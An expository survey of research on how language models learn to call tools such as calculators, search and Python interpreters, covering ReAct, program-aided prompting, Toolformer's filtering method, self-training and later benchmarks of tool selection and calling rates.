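Karpas, Abend and colleagues (May 2022) described in *MRKL Systems* a design that their company, AI21 Labs, had built around its own language models. The name, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. A neural network called the router sends each question to one of several expert modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no expert fits, the question goes to a general language model. For "I had three balls and lost one", the router has to choose the calculator and pass it 3 − 1.

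Extracting the numbers and the operation was the hard part. AI21's model could often do this with only worked examples in the prompt, but not reliably enough for a product. The team therefore used prompt-tuning, which keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt. After training on one-digit problems alone, the system got at least 98% of additions and multiplications right at every length up to nine digits. GPT-3, without a calculator, got 9% of five-digit additions right. But when the system was trained only on digits and tested on numbers spelled out as words, its accuracy fell to 16%.

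Program-aided language models go further than a single calculator call, because the model writes its whole solution as code. Suppose a printer holds 500 sheets and someone prints 12 single-sided copies of a 17-page report. The model writes:

```python
sheets_at_start = 500
copies = 12
pages_per_copy = 17
sheets_used = copies * pages_per_copy
answer = sheets_at_start - sheets_used
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 296, and the model never has to multiply 12 by 17. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, tested the method with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a harder version in which they had replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The scores are the percentage of problems solved:

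| Codex's method | GSM8K | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The interpreter mattered more than the code format. When Codex had to predict the output of the programs it wrote, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K. The model's earlier training also mattered, since chain of thought beat programs with an older OpenAI model that was weak at coding, but programs did better with its successors. Variable names had an effect too. Prompts with single letters in place of names like `sheets_used` scored 59.0%, compared with 71.8% for the full version, although Python treats both alike.

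In the same month, *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed nearly the same method and measured an average gain of about 12 points over chain of thought on eight datasets. The gain was largest on questions about company accounts, where numbers run into the millions. On one such dataset, FinQA, Codex's score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. In one problem, the program uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve a cubic equation for an unknown interest rate.

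Chen and colleagues also tried a prompt with an instruction and no examples. The model's programs averaged 66.1% accuracy on five sets of word problems, against 53.7% for GPT-3 with chain of thought, also without examples. The choice of model may explain part of the gap, since they ran most of their own experiments on Codex. They had to lower the probability of the `#` character because the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as Python comments instead of code.

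Neither method lets the model react to what the tool returns, since the program normally runs once, at the end. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loop in which the model writes a thought and then an action, and the harness appends an observation. If the question is which of two composers was born first, the model might write that it needs the first composer's birth year, then write the action `search[...]` with the composer's name. The harness returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page. In its next thought, the model notes the year and turns to the other composer. A `finish[...]` action ends the loop. Today's tool-calling loop has the same structure.

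Yao and colleagues ran ReAct on PaLM-540B, a Google model, with one to six examples in the prompt. They compared it with prompts that contained only thoughts (chain of thought) or only actions:

| Test | Thoughts only | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia pages) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
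| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop (buying from a simulated shop) | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct's average there was 57%, still above the best result for actions alone.

On HotpotQA, the model did slightly worse using ReAct with access to Wikipedia than using chain of thought alone. Yao and colleagues read 50 failures of each method. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful. The best results came from combining the two methods, for example by switching to chain of thought when ReAct did not finish within a few steps.

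Smaller models did not learn the pattern from examples. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, ReAct became the best method, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model using it outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods.

*ReAct* attributed its success to reasoning guiding action and action informing reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance. *ReAct* had reported that its prompts were robust, but its check varied them by reshuffling examples of the same type of household task,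 so it could not reveal this dependence.

### A fair comparison with no tools at all

Most of these papers compared one new method with baselines that put the model at a disadvantage. A common baseline was the new method's own prompt with the tool switched off, so the model had to make up the tool's output. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) kept that baseline but added ordinary chain of thought, since the best way to solve a problem without a tool may differ from the best way to solve it with one. It also gave every method the same tools, Google Search for knowledge questions and a calculator for arithmetic.

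The study, mostly by Google researchers, tested four models: GPT-3, Flan-UL2-20B, Flan-PaLM-62B and Flan-PaLM-540B. It used four datasets. Questions in StrategyQA and MuSiQue require facts about people, places and things, while those in GSM8K and DROP require arithmetic. Published examples might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers wrote 184 new ones. They built prompts with three, five and seven examples and ran 342 experiments, each on 250 or 500 questions (slightly fewer for StrategyQA).

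In 10 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the method with the best average score did not use tools. On StrategyQA and DROP, a no-tool method scored best with all four models. Tools did better on GSM8K and MuSiQue, where a tool method came first with three of the four models on each dataset. On the search tasks, though, the study tried more tool methods than baselines, so a tool method was more likely to come first by luck.

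The models called tools in 70–80% of cases with one method and over 90% with the others, but many of their failures began with a wrong input to the tool. This was true of about 80% of the arithmetic failures and 60% of the search failures among the 50 that the researchers examined. Google Search itself caused only about 10% of the search failures. The results were similar for rare names and large numbers, where a tool should help most, except that Flan-UL2 gained from the calculator, mostly on the easier problems.

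Jacovi and colleagues also compared calling a tool while writing, as ReAct does, with correcting an answer afterwards. In a correcting method called RARR, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check each claim, searches for them, and revises whatever the results contradict. Correcting afterwards was clearly better for search, but neither approach had a consistent advantage for the calculator. The researchers suggest that text on the internet often shows people planning a calculation but rarely a search query, so models have had fewer examples of planning searches to imitate. Correcting also used more tokens on the search tasks. Across all methods, tools made prompts 5 to 10 times as long and outputs 2 to 5 times as long.

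These results seem to contradict the gains from program-aided prompting, but Jacovi and colleagues gave their models a calculator and did not test whole programs. Chen and colleagues found that using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in a finished chain of thought raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1% to only 65.4%, while programs reached 71.6%. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which leaves a calculator little to correct. Jacovi and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and their models may have seen the test questions in training, which would favour answers without tools.

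In a summary of *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) concluded that training models to use tools looked more promising than few-shot prompting, and named Gemini, GPT-4 and Command-R as models whose developers had started such training.

### What training changed

A current model that has been fine-tuned on conversations containing tool calls can usually call a calculator correctly without a worked example. The prompt only has to tell it which tools exist. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), most closed models produced the required format more than 95% of the time without examples or extra training.

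Small models still benefit a great deal from examples. *Meta-Tool* (2026) measured their average success on four benchmarks with and without documentation and five worked examples:

| | No documentation | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.5% | 25.5% |
| Five examples | 42.0% | 47.0% |

Documentation added 22 points on its own but only 5 when the prompt already had examples, so the two seem to supply much of the same information. Examples helped least, by 4 points, with command-line tasks, which the models had probably met often in training. Examples may add nothing for stronger models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models did about as well on mathematics problems with instructions alone, though it did not test tool calls.

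Trained models can still fail to call a tool because of how a user phrases a question. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked open models multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many heavy atoms one contains, in five wordings that never mentioned tools. The available programs could answer every question. A model that called one was right at least 97% of the time, so accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the model called a program. Phi-4 called one in about half its attempts and scored 75%, but it scored 98% when the researchers put the program's answer in the prompt.

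These models wrote their calls as plain text, in a format described in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's call rate varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. When the researchers switched it and two other models to the native format, which their developers had trained them on, all three called the tool every time. One rewrite of the tool description had almost the same effect, but another did not. On mathematics problems, where a calculator supplies only part of the solution, Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the wording, even in the native format.

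Developers can discourage tool calls on purpose to save time and money, but an instruction about the answer can also suppress them by accident. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of attempts when the prompt asked for only the answer, and in at least 61% under the other wordings. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) tested two models that operated a computer through screenshots and also had tools for 230 of the 309 tasks. The reasoning model called the tools in only 24% of those tasks, and the other model in 14%.

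### Descriptions and names

When several tools could do a job, small changes in their definitions affect which one a model picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. Some of this influence is useful. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it raised the tool's selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%.

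Promotional wording in a tool's description can also affect whether a model picks it. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two tools, only one of which was promoted this way. At the mildest level of praise, o4-mini picked the promoted tool 94% of the time and Claude 58%, compared with 50% for an even split. At one stronger level, Claude picked it only 29% of the time. This breakdown by model was exploratory, but such large differences suggest that a model's training affects how it responds to marketing.

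The names of a tool's inputs can matter even more than its description. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, collected definitions of 367,174 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, including 169 called `send_email` with 78 different sets of inputs. They then offered five recent models pairs of tools that differed in a single detail. The models chose an email tool only 1–10% of the time when its `to` field was renamed `recipient_id`, compared with 35–51% when the field was renamed `receiver`.

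A plausible reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, while the user supplied an email address. If so, the models are sensibly using the input fields to judge whether a tool fits the request. When a user wanted to copy in another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models correctly chose it. When tools differed only in name, the models often chose the first one in the list.

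### Adding experience to the prompt

A tool's definition describes its inputs but not what helps a long task succeed, such as which call usually comes first or how to recover from a common error. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, Findings of ACL, 2026) tests whether a prompt can supply this knowledge. The system stores solved tasks in a database. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar old requests and adds what worked for them to the prompt.

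They tried four forms of this material. The most concrete was the sequence of calls that had solved the old task, and another was a short summary of the lessons from it. The other two were more abstract: a general script and a description of strategy, each for a whole category of requests. The concrete forms helped more, and combining all four did not reliably help further. With abstract advice, the model has to identify the category and then work out the calls itself, and it can go wrong at either step.

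On AppWorld, where a model writes code to operate simulated apps, adding stored call sequences to a ReAct prompt raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 10.1% to 26.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 16.7% to 27.4%. General reminders to consider the user's intent, reflect on errors or keep track of progress helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Hao and colleagues also had the model propose several candidate calls at each step and then choose among them. On a benchmark of multi-step function calls, stored experience and this sampling together raised Qwen3-8B's score from 32.75% to 46%. Reinforcement learning with the stored experience in the training prompts raised it to 48.25%. GPT-5 scored 37.75% with ordinary function calling, but the comparison favors Qwen3-8B, which could draw on solved examples from the same benchmark. The method would help less with tasks unlike any in the database.

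The stored sequences also did little for tasks that were already too hard for the model. On AppWorld's more difficult test set, they raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 3.8% to 4.8%. Hao and colleagues suggest more training or better examples of how to solve such tasks.

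## Can a model teach itself where a tool call helps?

Developers can train a model to call tools instead of prompting it to do so in every request. Training takes thousands of texts that contain good calls, and few such texts exist. Some early projects paid crowd workers to write them, but this is expensive, and people can't easily tell which calls a particular model needs. A model may give a composer's birthplace correctly without a tool and still get a three-digit sum wrong. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers worked out how software, and then the model itself, could choose where to put the calls.

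### Calculator marks in school mathematics

GSM8K, the set of school word problems on which Gao and colleagues tested program-aided prompting, comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper by OpenAI researchers. Its 8,500 problems have written solutions, and the solutions contain marks for a calculator:

```
Natalia sold 48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24 clips in May.
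```

Contractors wrote the solutions, and Cobbe and colleagues then added the marks using fixed rules and a fine-tuned language model. This method almost never produced a wrong mark but often left a calculation unmarked.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the solutions. During training, the marks were ordinary tokens for the model to predict. At test time, when the model wrote `<<48/2=`, a program evaluated 48/2 in Python and wrote 24 in place of the model's own prediction. If the expression was invalid, the model continued as usual. The result appeared directly in the model's output, not in a separate message.

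A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but it doesn't correct a model that sets up the wrong calculation. One test problem asks how much food a kennel's dogs eat in a week if three German shepherds each eat 5 kg a day and two bulldogs each eat 3 kg. The fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters wrote 5 × 7 = 35, 3 × 7 = 21 and 35 + 21 = 56. Each calculation is right, but the model left out the number of dogs of each breed. The correct answer is 147 kg.

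### Practising against an answer key

The GSM8K method needs solutions that someone has already written out step by step. In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) started from much less. They gave T5 models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters a search tool for real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, and a formula solver for word problems from MathQA. They had 150 examples of searches and about 2,000 of formulas.

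Parisi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these examples, then ran it on the rest of the training questions, whose answers they knew. For each question, the model generated up to 600 attempts, each with a tool input, the tool's real output and a final answer. They added every attempt with a right answer to the training set and used the larger set for the next round of fine-tuning. They call this "self-play", though the model interacts with a tool rather than playing against a copy of itself.

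One round clearly improved the models over the examples alone, and scores kept rising over three rounds. On Natural Questions, the 220-million-parameter model with search outperformed the 3-billion-parameter model without it. But the search was unusually easy because the index held only the Wikipedia passages that the dataset supplies as containing the answers.

In *TALM*, the model learns from a call only if the researchers already have the right answer to the question. Every training example also contains a call, so the model learns how to call a tool but never sees a case where it should answer directly.

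### Toolformer: using the next words as the answer key

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) removed the need for questions with marked answers. It counts a tool call as useful if the result makes the next words in a text easier for the model to predict, so any web page can serve as training material.

The team, mostly at Meta, started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web text. They gave the model access to a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a program that translates text into English, and Atlas, a language model that retrieves documents to answer questions. The method has four steps.

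**Sampling.** For each tool, a prompt shows GPT-J a few texts with calls written into them (five for the calculator), then a new text to annotate. The software computes the probability that GPT-J would open a call at each position in the new text. It keeps the five most probable positions, dropping any at or below 5%, and has GPT-J write up to five calls at each. Good calculator calls are rare, so for that tool the team removed the 5% minimum and allowed up to 20 positions with up to ten calls each.

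**Execution.** The software runs every call and records the result.

**Filtering.** This step decides which calls GPT-J will learn from. Suppose the text consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the candidate call belongs just before token xᵢ. The software measures how badly GPT-J predicts the next five tokens when some extra material z precedes the text:

L(z) = −Σₜ wₜ · ln p(xᵢ₊ₜ | z, x₁ … xᵢ₊ₜ₋₁), for t = 0 to 4.

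Here p is the probability that GPT-J gives to the token that actually comes next, and L is called the loss. If GPT-J predicts every token with certainty, the loss is zero. The weights wₜ are 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07, so the first token after the call counts most. The software then computes two numbers:

L⁺ = L(the call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(the call without its result)

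It keeps the call only if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

**Fine-tuning.** The software inserts each surviving call and its result into the original text, just before xᵢ, and the team fine-tunes GPT-J on the annotated texts. When the resulting model, Toolformer, writes a call, the harness inserts the result at that point in the text.

### One call through the filter

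The paper gives this sentence as an example of Toolformer's output, with the call `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]` in front of "29%":

"Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test."

Suppose the web text contained the same sentence without the call, and GPT-J proposed the call at that position. The table gives invented probabilities for the next five tokens.

| Next token | Weight | Nothing added | Call, no result | Call and result |
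|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| % | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| passed | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Loss L** | | **1.78** | **1.55** | **0.61** |

Without a call, the loss is 0.33 × 3.91 + 0.27 × 0.11 + 0.20 × 0.11 + 0.13 × 3.00 + 0.07 × 0.69 = 1.78, where the second number in each product is the negative log of a token's probability (3.91 is −ln 0.02). Adding the call without its result lowers the loss to 1.55, because a proportion is easier to predict after "400 / 1400". L⁻ is the smaller of these two losses, 1.55, and L⁺, the loss with both the call and its result, is 0.61. The difference of 0.94 exceeds the calculator's threshold of 0.5, so the call is kept. A threshold of 1.0 would have excluded it.

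Comparing with the call without its result matters because the words of a call can reveal the answer on their own. If GPT-J wrote a search for "Ghana flag red meaning", the query alone would make words about flags more likely, even if the search returned nothing. The filter counts only the improvement that the tool's result adds.

When a result improves only the first token, as here, a gain of 0.5 requires that token's probability to rise by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, because the token has a weight of one third. A gain of 1.0 requires a factor of e³, or about 20. If GPT-J already gives "29" a 25% chance, even a perfect calculator can only quadruple that probability, so the filter rejects the call. The filter therefore tends to keep calls for information that GPT-J lacks. This comes close to measuring tool necessity, which is whether a given model would fail without the tool.

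The filter also depends on the text being correct. If the web page had wrongly said 31%, the calculator's correct 0.29 would not have helped to predict that figure, and the software would have discarded a good call. The filter also looks only five tokens ahead, so it doesn't count any help that a search gives two paragraphs later.

Most high-scoring calls are sensible. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before "6,853 kilometers", scored 2.08. For the text "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J generated a call dividing 85 by 23, which scored −0.02. The filter is not perfect, though. For the phrase "Catch this fast train to success!", a search returned an article about a 1971 pop single and still scored 0.92, just under the threshold for searches.

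When GPT-J proposes a call, its input includes the text that comes after the call. One annotated sentence about the temperature of Venus gives the division 735 / 499 in brackets after the answer, so GPT-J only had to copy it. Toolformer has to generate the expression without the text that follows. Schick and colleagues removed such examples for the translator, where the phrase to translate sometimes appeared only later in the text.

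### What Toolformer could do

The team tested Toolformer with instructions alone and no worked examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
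| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On the word problems, Toolformer scored more than twice as high as GPT-3, a model 25 times its size, and it called the calculator on 97.9% of them. GPT-3's scores are low partly because of how it was tested. This was the original 2020 model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and it was neither given examples to imitate nor asked to show its working. The scoring also took the first number in most outputs as the answer, which would penalise a model that reasoned in steps. With worked examples, models of that generation did far better on similar problems, as the Codex results in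 the previous section show.

The T-REx result depends heavily on the tool. On that test and two similar ones, Toolformer passed 98.1% of the items to Atlas, a second language model built to answer factual questions. For these items, Toolformer only had to turn a statement with a gap into a question and copy the reply.

GPT-3 stayed ahead on the last three tests, for which the team had disabled Atlas because its developers had trained it on Natural Questions. That left Toolformer with Wikipedia search, which often returned poor matches, and it couldn't rephrase the query or look at further results. How much a search engine helps depends on how well the model can use it, and in 2023 GPT-3 did better from memory than Toolformer did with one simple search.

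Calls to the translator helped in all six languages the team tested. Toolformer still did not consistently outperform plain GPT-J, because the extra training on web text had damaged its performance in some languages.

Toolformer also did better than GPT-J on mathematics with its calls disabled, scoring 14.8% on ASDiv to GPT-J's 7.5%. Schick and colleagues suspect that reading many calculations with correct results improved the model's own arithmetic. Another possible cause is that the training set included only texts in which at least one call had survived the filter, and for the calculator these were pages full of related numbers. A control model fine-tuned on web text with neither the calls nor this selection scored 9.6%, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

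Learning to call tools did not harm the model's general ability, as measured by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). On Wikipedia articles, GPT-J scored 9.9, and both the control model and Toolformer without calls scored 10.3. The small increase came from the additional web text, not the calls.

### How large must the model be?

Schick and colleagues repeated the training with four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The two smallest scored about the same with and without tools. Calls began to help at around 775 million parameters, except for Wikipedia search, which helped smaller models too. From there up to 6.7 billion, the models got better both at answering unaided and at using tools, so the gap between their scores with and without tools remained large. That is evidence against the idea that a model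 benefits less from tools as it grows, but the largest model tested was small by today's standards.

The figure of 775 million applies to this method and these models. The 220-million-parameter version of TALM had already gained from search. In December 2025 Google released FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model for calling functions on phones and other small devices (Ji, 2026, *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*). Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* page reports that further fine-tuning on phone commands raised the model's accuracy by 47% over the base version.

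A small model's early training data may matter more for tool use than its exact size. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two Spanish-language security models of the same design. The smaller one, with 662 million parameters, was trained mostly on code and technical text, and only about 0.1% of its training data was instructions and responses. It wrote well-formed tool calls in six out of six checks. The larger one, with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained mostly on web pages and then on about six billion tokens of tool-use data. It wrote no well-formed calls, and at the point where a call should begin, it gave the opening marker a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

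An automatic benchmark had rated the two models almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.65, because it gave credit for mentioning a tool's name in prose. Santillana fine-tuned the larger model for about three hours on a more varied mix of examples, which raised its rate of well-formed calls from 10% to 96%. The two models differ in size and training length as well as training data, so the comparison suggests a cause but doesn't isolate it.

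### Did Toolformer decide when to call?

The abstract of *Toolformer* states that the model learns to decide when to call a tool. The high call rates in the main results, however, come from a setting that the researchers chose. Normally the model would start a call only if the marker that opens a call was the single most probable next token. For the main results, the harness started a call whenever that marker was among the ten most probable tokens. The paper also reports what happened under other settings:

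| A call starts if the marker is | T-REx: items with a call | T-REx: score | WebQS: items with a call | WebQS: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never allowed | 0% | 34.9 | 0% | 18.9 |
| the most probable token | 40.3% | 47.8 | 8.5% | 19.3 |
| among the top 3 | 82.8% | 52.9 | 99.3% | 26.3 |
| among the top 10 | 98.1% | 53.5 | 100% | 26.3 |

Under the normal rule, the model chose fairly well when to call a tool on T-REx. It called one on 40.3% of the items. Without tools, it got 34.9% of all items right and 44.3% of the items where it chose not to call, which implies about 21% on the items where it did call. With the call, it got 53% of those right. It therefore made its calls on the harder items, where they raised accuracy by about 32 points. The looser rule extended calls to nearly all the remaining items, where they raised accuracy by only about 10 points on average.

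On WebQS the model again called the tool more often on harder questions, but it called far too rarely. It answered 91.5% of the questions from memory and got 19.9% of those right, while calling the tool on every question would have brought the overall score to 26.3%. Toolformer's calls therefore tracked difficulty to some extent, but its threshold for calling was badly set, in a different way on each test. The call rate on WebQS rose from 8.5% to 99.3% when the call marker only had to be among the three most probable tokens at some point in the answer, rather than the most probable.

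The looser rule raised the scores, but the model was no longer selective about when to call a tool. On T-REx with the top-three rule, the model was 29.0% accurate on the items it answered without a tool, below its average across all items with tools disabled. For the headline results, the researchers in effect decided when to call a tool, and Toolformer chose which one and wrote its input.

The tests could not have shown much about whether the model avoids unnecessary calls. Schick and colleagues picked tasks where they expected at least one tool to help, so a model that called a tool every time was not penalized. They measured performance on ordinary text only with tool calls disabled. The filter also ignores the time and other resources a call uses, so a slow search and an instant calculation count the same if they lower the loss by the same amount. Later studies have tested more directly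 whether models call tools when they need them.

### What Toolformer could not learn

Toolformer could make only one call per input. The team set this limit to stop the model from calling tools in an endless loop, but it would not have learned to combine calls from its training data either. GPT-J proposed the calls for each tool separately, so no example used one tool's result as input to another.

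The TempLAMA test asks for facts that change over time, such as a footballer's current club. The sensible approach is to look up today's date and then ask a question that includes it, which takes two calls. Toolformer used the calendar on only 0.2% of these questions and scored 16.3%, against 15.5% for GPT-3.

The method also wastes a lot of text. The team processed more than a million documents to get 3,680 texts with useful calculator calls, even after first searching for pages with related numbers. For Wikipedia search, they got about 61,000 texts. Whether Toolformer made a call also often depended on the exact wording of the input. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski still found this weakness in some open models in 2026.

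### Converting solutions that already exist

Examples were easier to produce for arithmetic. In *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues converted existing collections of solved problems into more than 300,000 examples with calculator calls. For one collection of 100,000 free-text solutions, their software looked for equations, evaluated the left side, and inserted a call only if the result matched the number written on the right. Like Toolformer's filter, this method uses the original text to check the call, but it tests for a match instead of measuring a change in probability.

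The converted solutions often contain several calls in a row, with later ones using earlier results:

```
32-3-2 = [calculator: 27] 27 dollars left.
27/3 = [calculator: 9] 9 dollars on the turkey.
27-9 = [calculator: 18] 18 dollars left.
```

(The originals use tags like those in a web page.) Kadlčík and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on these examples, and others on the same problems without the calls. The models trained with calls gave roughly twice as many correct answers. The best of them, with 3 billion parameters, solved 46.7% of SVAMP, compared with 29.4% for Toolformer. It was trained only on word problems, while Toolformer learned to use five tools from general web text.

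On one collection, calculator calls made little or no difference for two of the three models. The software had found only 1.6 equations per solution there, and the trained models then used the calculator inconsistently. A model evidently learns how often to call a tool from how often its training examples do, even when calls are missing only because the conversion failed to add them. Kadlčík and colleagues also complain that earlier tool-using models, including TALM and Toolformer, had not been released, which made the results hard to reproduce.

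### Hints for a model that reasons at length

In *START*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) wanted the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to run Python while it reasoned. They tried plain requests, carefully designed prompts and worked examples, but none of these got the model into a useful habit of calling Python. They suspect that training on hard problems weakened its ability to follow instructions.

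They then inserted the suggestion into the model's own reasoning. After words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often signal a change of approach, the software added a sentence like "maybe using Python here is a good idea" and the opening of a code block. The model continued from there, wrote a program, received the output and kept reasoning. It could already use the tool but almost never started a call on its own.

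To train the model to do this unprompted, the researchers ran it on 50,000 mathematics and programming problems, with and without hints. They kept about 12,000 problems that it had failed unaided and solved with the help of Python, and fine-tuned it on those solutions. The fine-tuned model then attempted all the problems again, without hints, to produce a larger training set for the final model, START.

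The results include a control that most of the earlier work lacks. The researchers also fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview on its own correct solutions to the same problems, without Python:

| Test | Original model | Trained without Python | START |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.1% | 58.5% | 63.6% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
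| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 41.4% | 42.1% | 47.3% |

Extra training on the problems alone helped little, so most of the gain comes from Python. On AIME, the last two columns differ by only four problems out of 30, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is a gain on every test. On the science questions, START improved in physics and chemistry but not in biology, where the questions depend more on knowledge than on calculation.

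People helped the model teach itself by writing the hints and choosing where to insert them. Hints without fine-tuning raised the AIME 2024 score to 60% after three rounds. Li and colleagues needed the fine-tuning to make the model call Python unprompted, and it brought a further gain.

### Self-training without any examples

Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, asked whether an instruction-following model could do without examples altogether. They described a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had it answer questions from TriviaQA and GSM8K, and fine-tuned it on its own correct attempts. They then tested it on those two sets and on two others, including PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things:

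| | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 77.5% | 63.2% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| Tools in the prompt | 75.0% | 58.4% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| Tools, after self-training | 78.9% | 61.3% | 40.6% | 35.3% |
| Questions with a call, after self-training | 7.3% | 4.6% | 7.9% | 35.5% |

Offering the tools made the untrained model worse on three of the four tests. Self-training recovered most of the loss and gave a real gain only on PopQA, where the model is least likely to know the answer. The model also became more selective, calling a tool for about a third of the PopQA questions and fewer than a tenth of the questions on the other tests (last row).

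This selectivity depended on the training set. The model in the table learned from all its correct attempts, with and without calls. Luo and colleagues also trained a version only on correct attempts that contained a call, as *TALM* had done. In their development tests, this change raised the call rate on GSM8K from 7% to 75% and lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 48.6%. Most of the calls in that training set were probably unnecessary, since the model could often solve such problems unaided, and a right answer after a call doesn't show that the call was needed.

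Luo and colleagues also tried a stricter selection, using pairs of answers to the same question, one right with a tool and one wrong without. Training the model to prefer the first answer did no better than the plain prompt on three of the four tests. *START* selected its first training set by nearly the same condition and got large gains. The two projects differ in model, tool, amount of data and training method, so the condition alone evidently does not decide the outcome. Luo and colleagues also ran only one round, while *TALM* kept improving over three.

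### How later work selects examples

Toolformer's test of a tool call, whether the result helps to predict what comes next, is still used in modified form. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, applies a version of it to whole sequences of calls. It keeps a sequence if the calls and their results help a separate model, and compares this with keeping every sequence that ended in a right answer. It then tests what the trained models learned by giving only their calls and results, without reasoning or answers, to Qwen3.5-9B. Calls from the model trained on the helpful sequences were consistently more useful. This test favours that model because it closely resembles the rule used to select its training data, but it does show that the information a call returns is a better sign of a good call than a right answer at the end.

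Teaching a model when not to call a tool remains harder than teaching it when to call one, especially if the model is small. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that public training sets contain turns in which the assistant declines to act. Filtering these turns one way taught a small model not to call tools, while filtering them the other way taught it not to decline. Santillana's two models also had trouble declining. When a question mentioned a shell command or a known security flaw but needed no tool, the smaller model answered without a call only 9% of the time, and the repaired larger one 17%.

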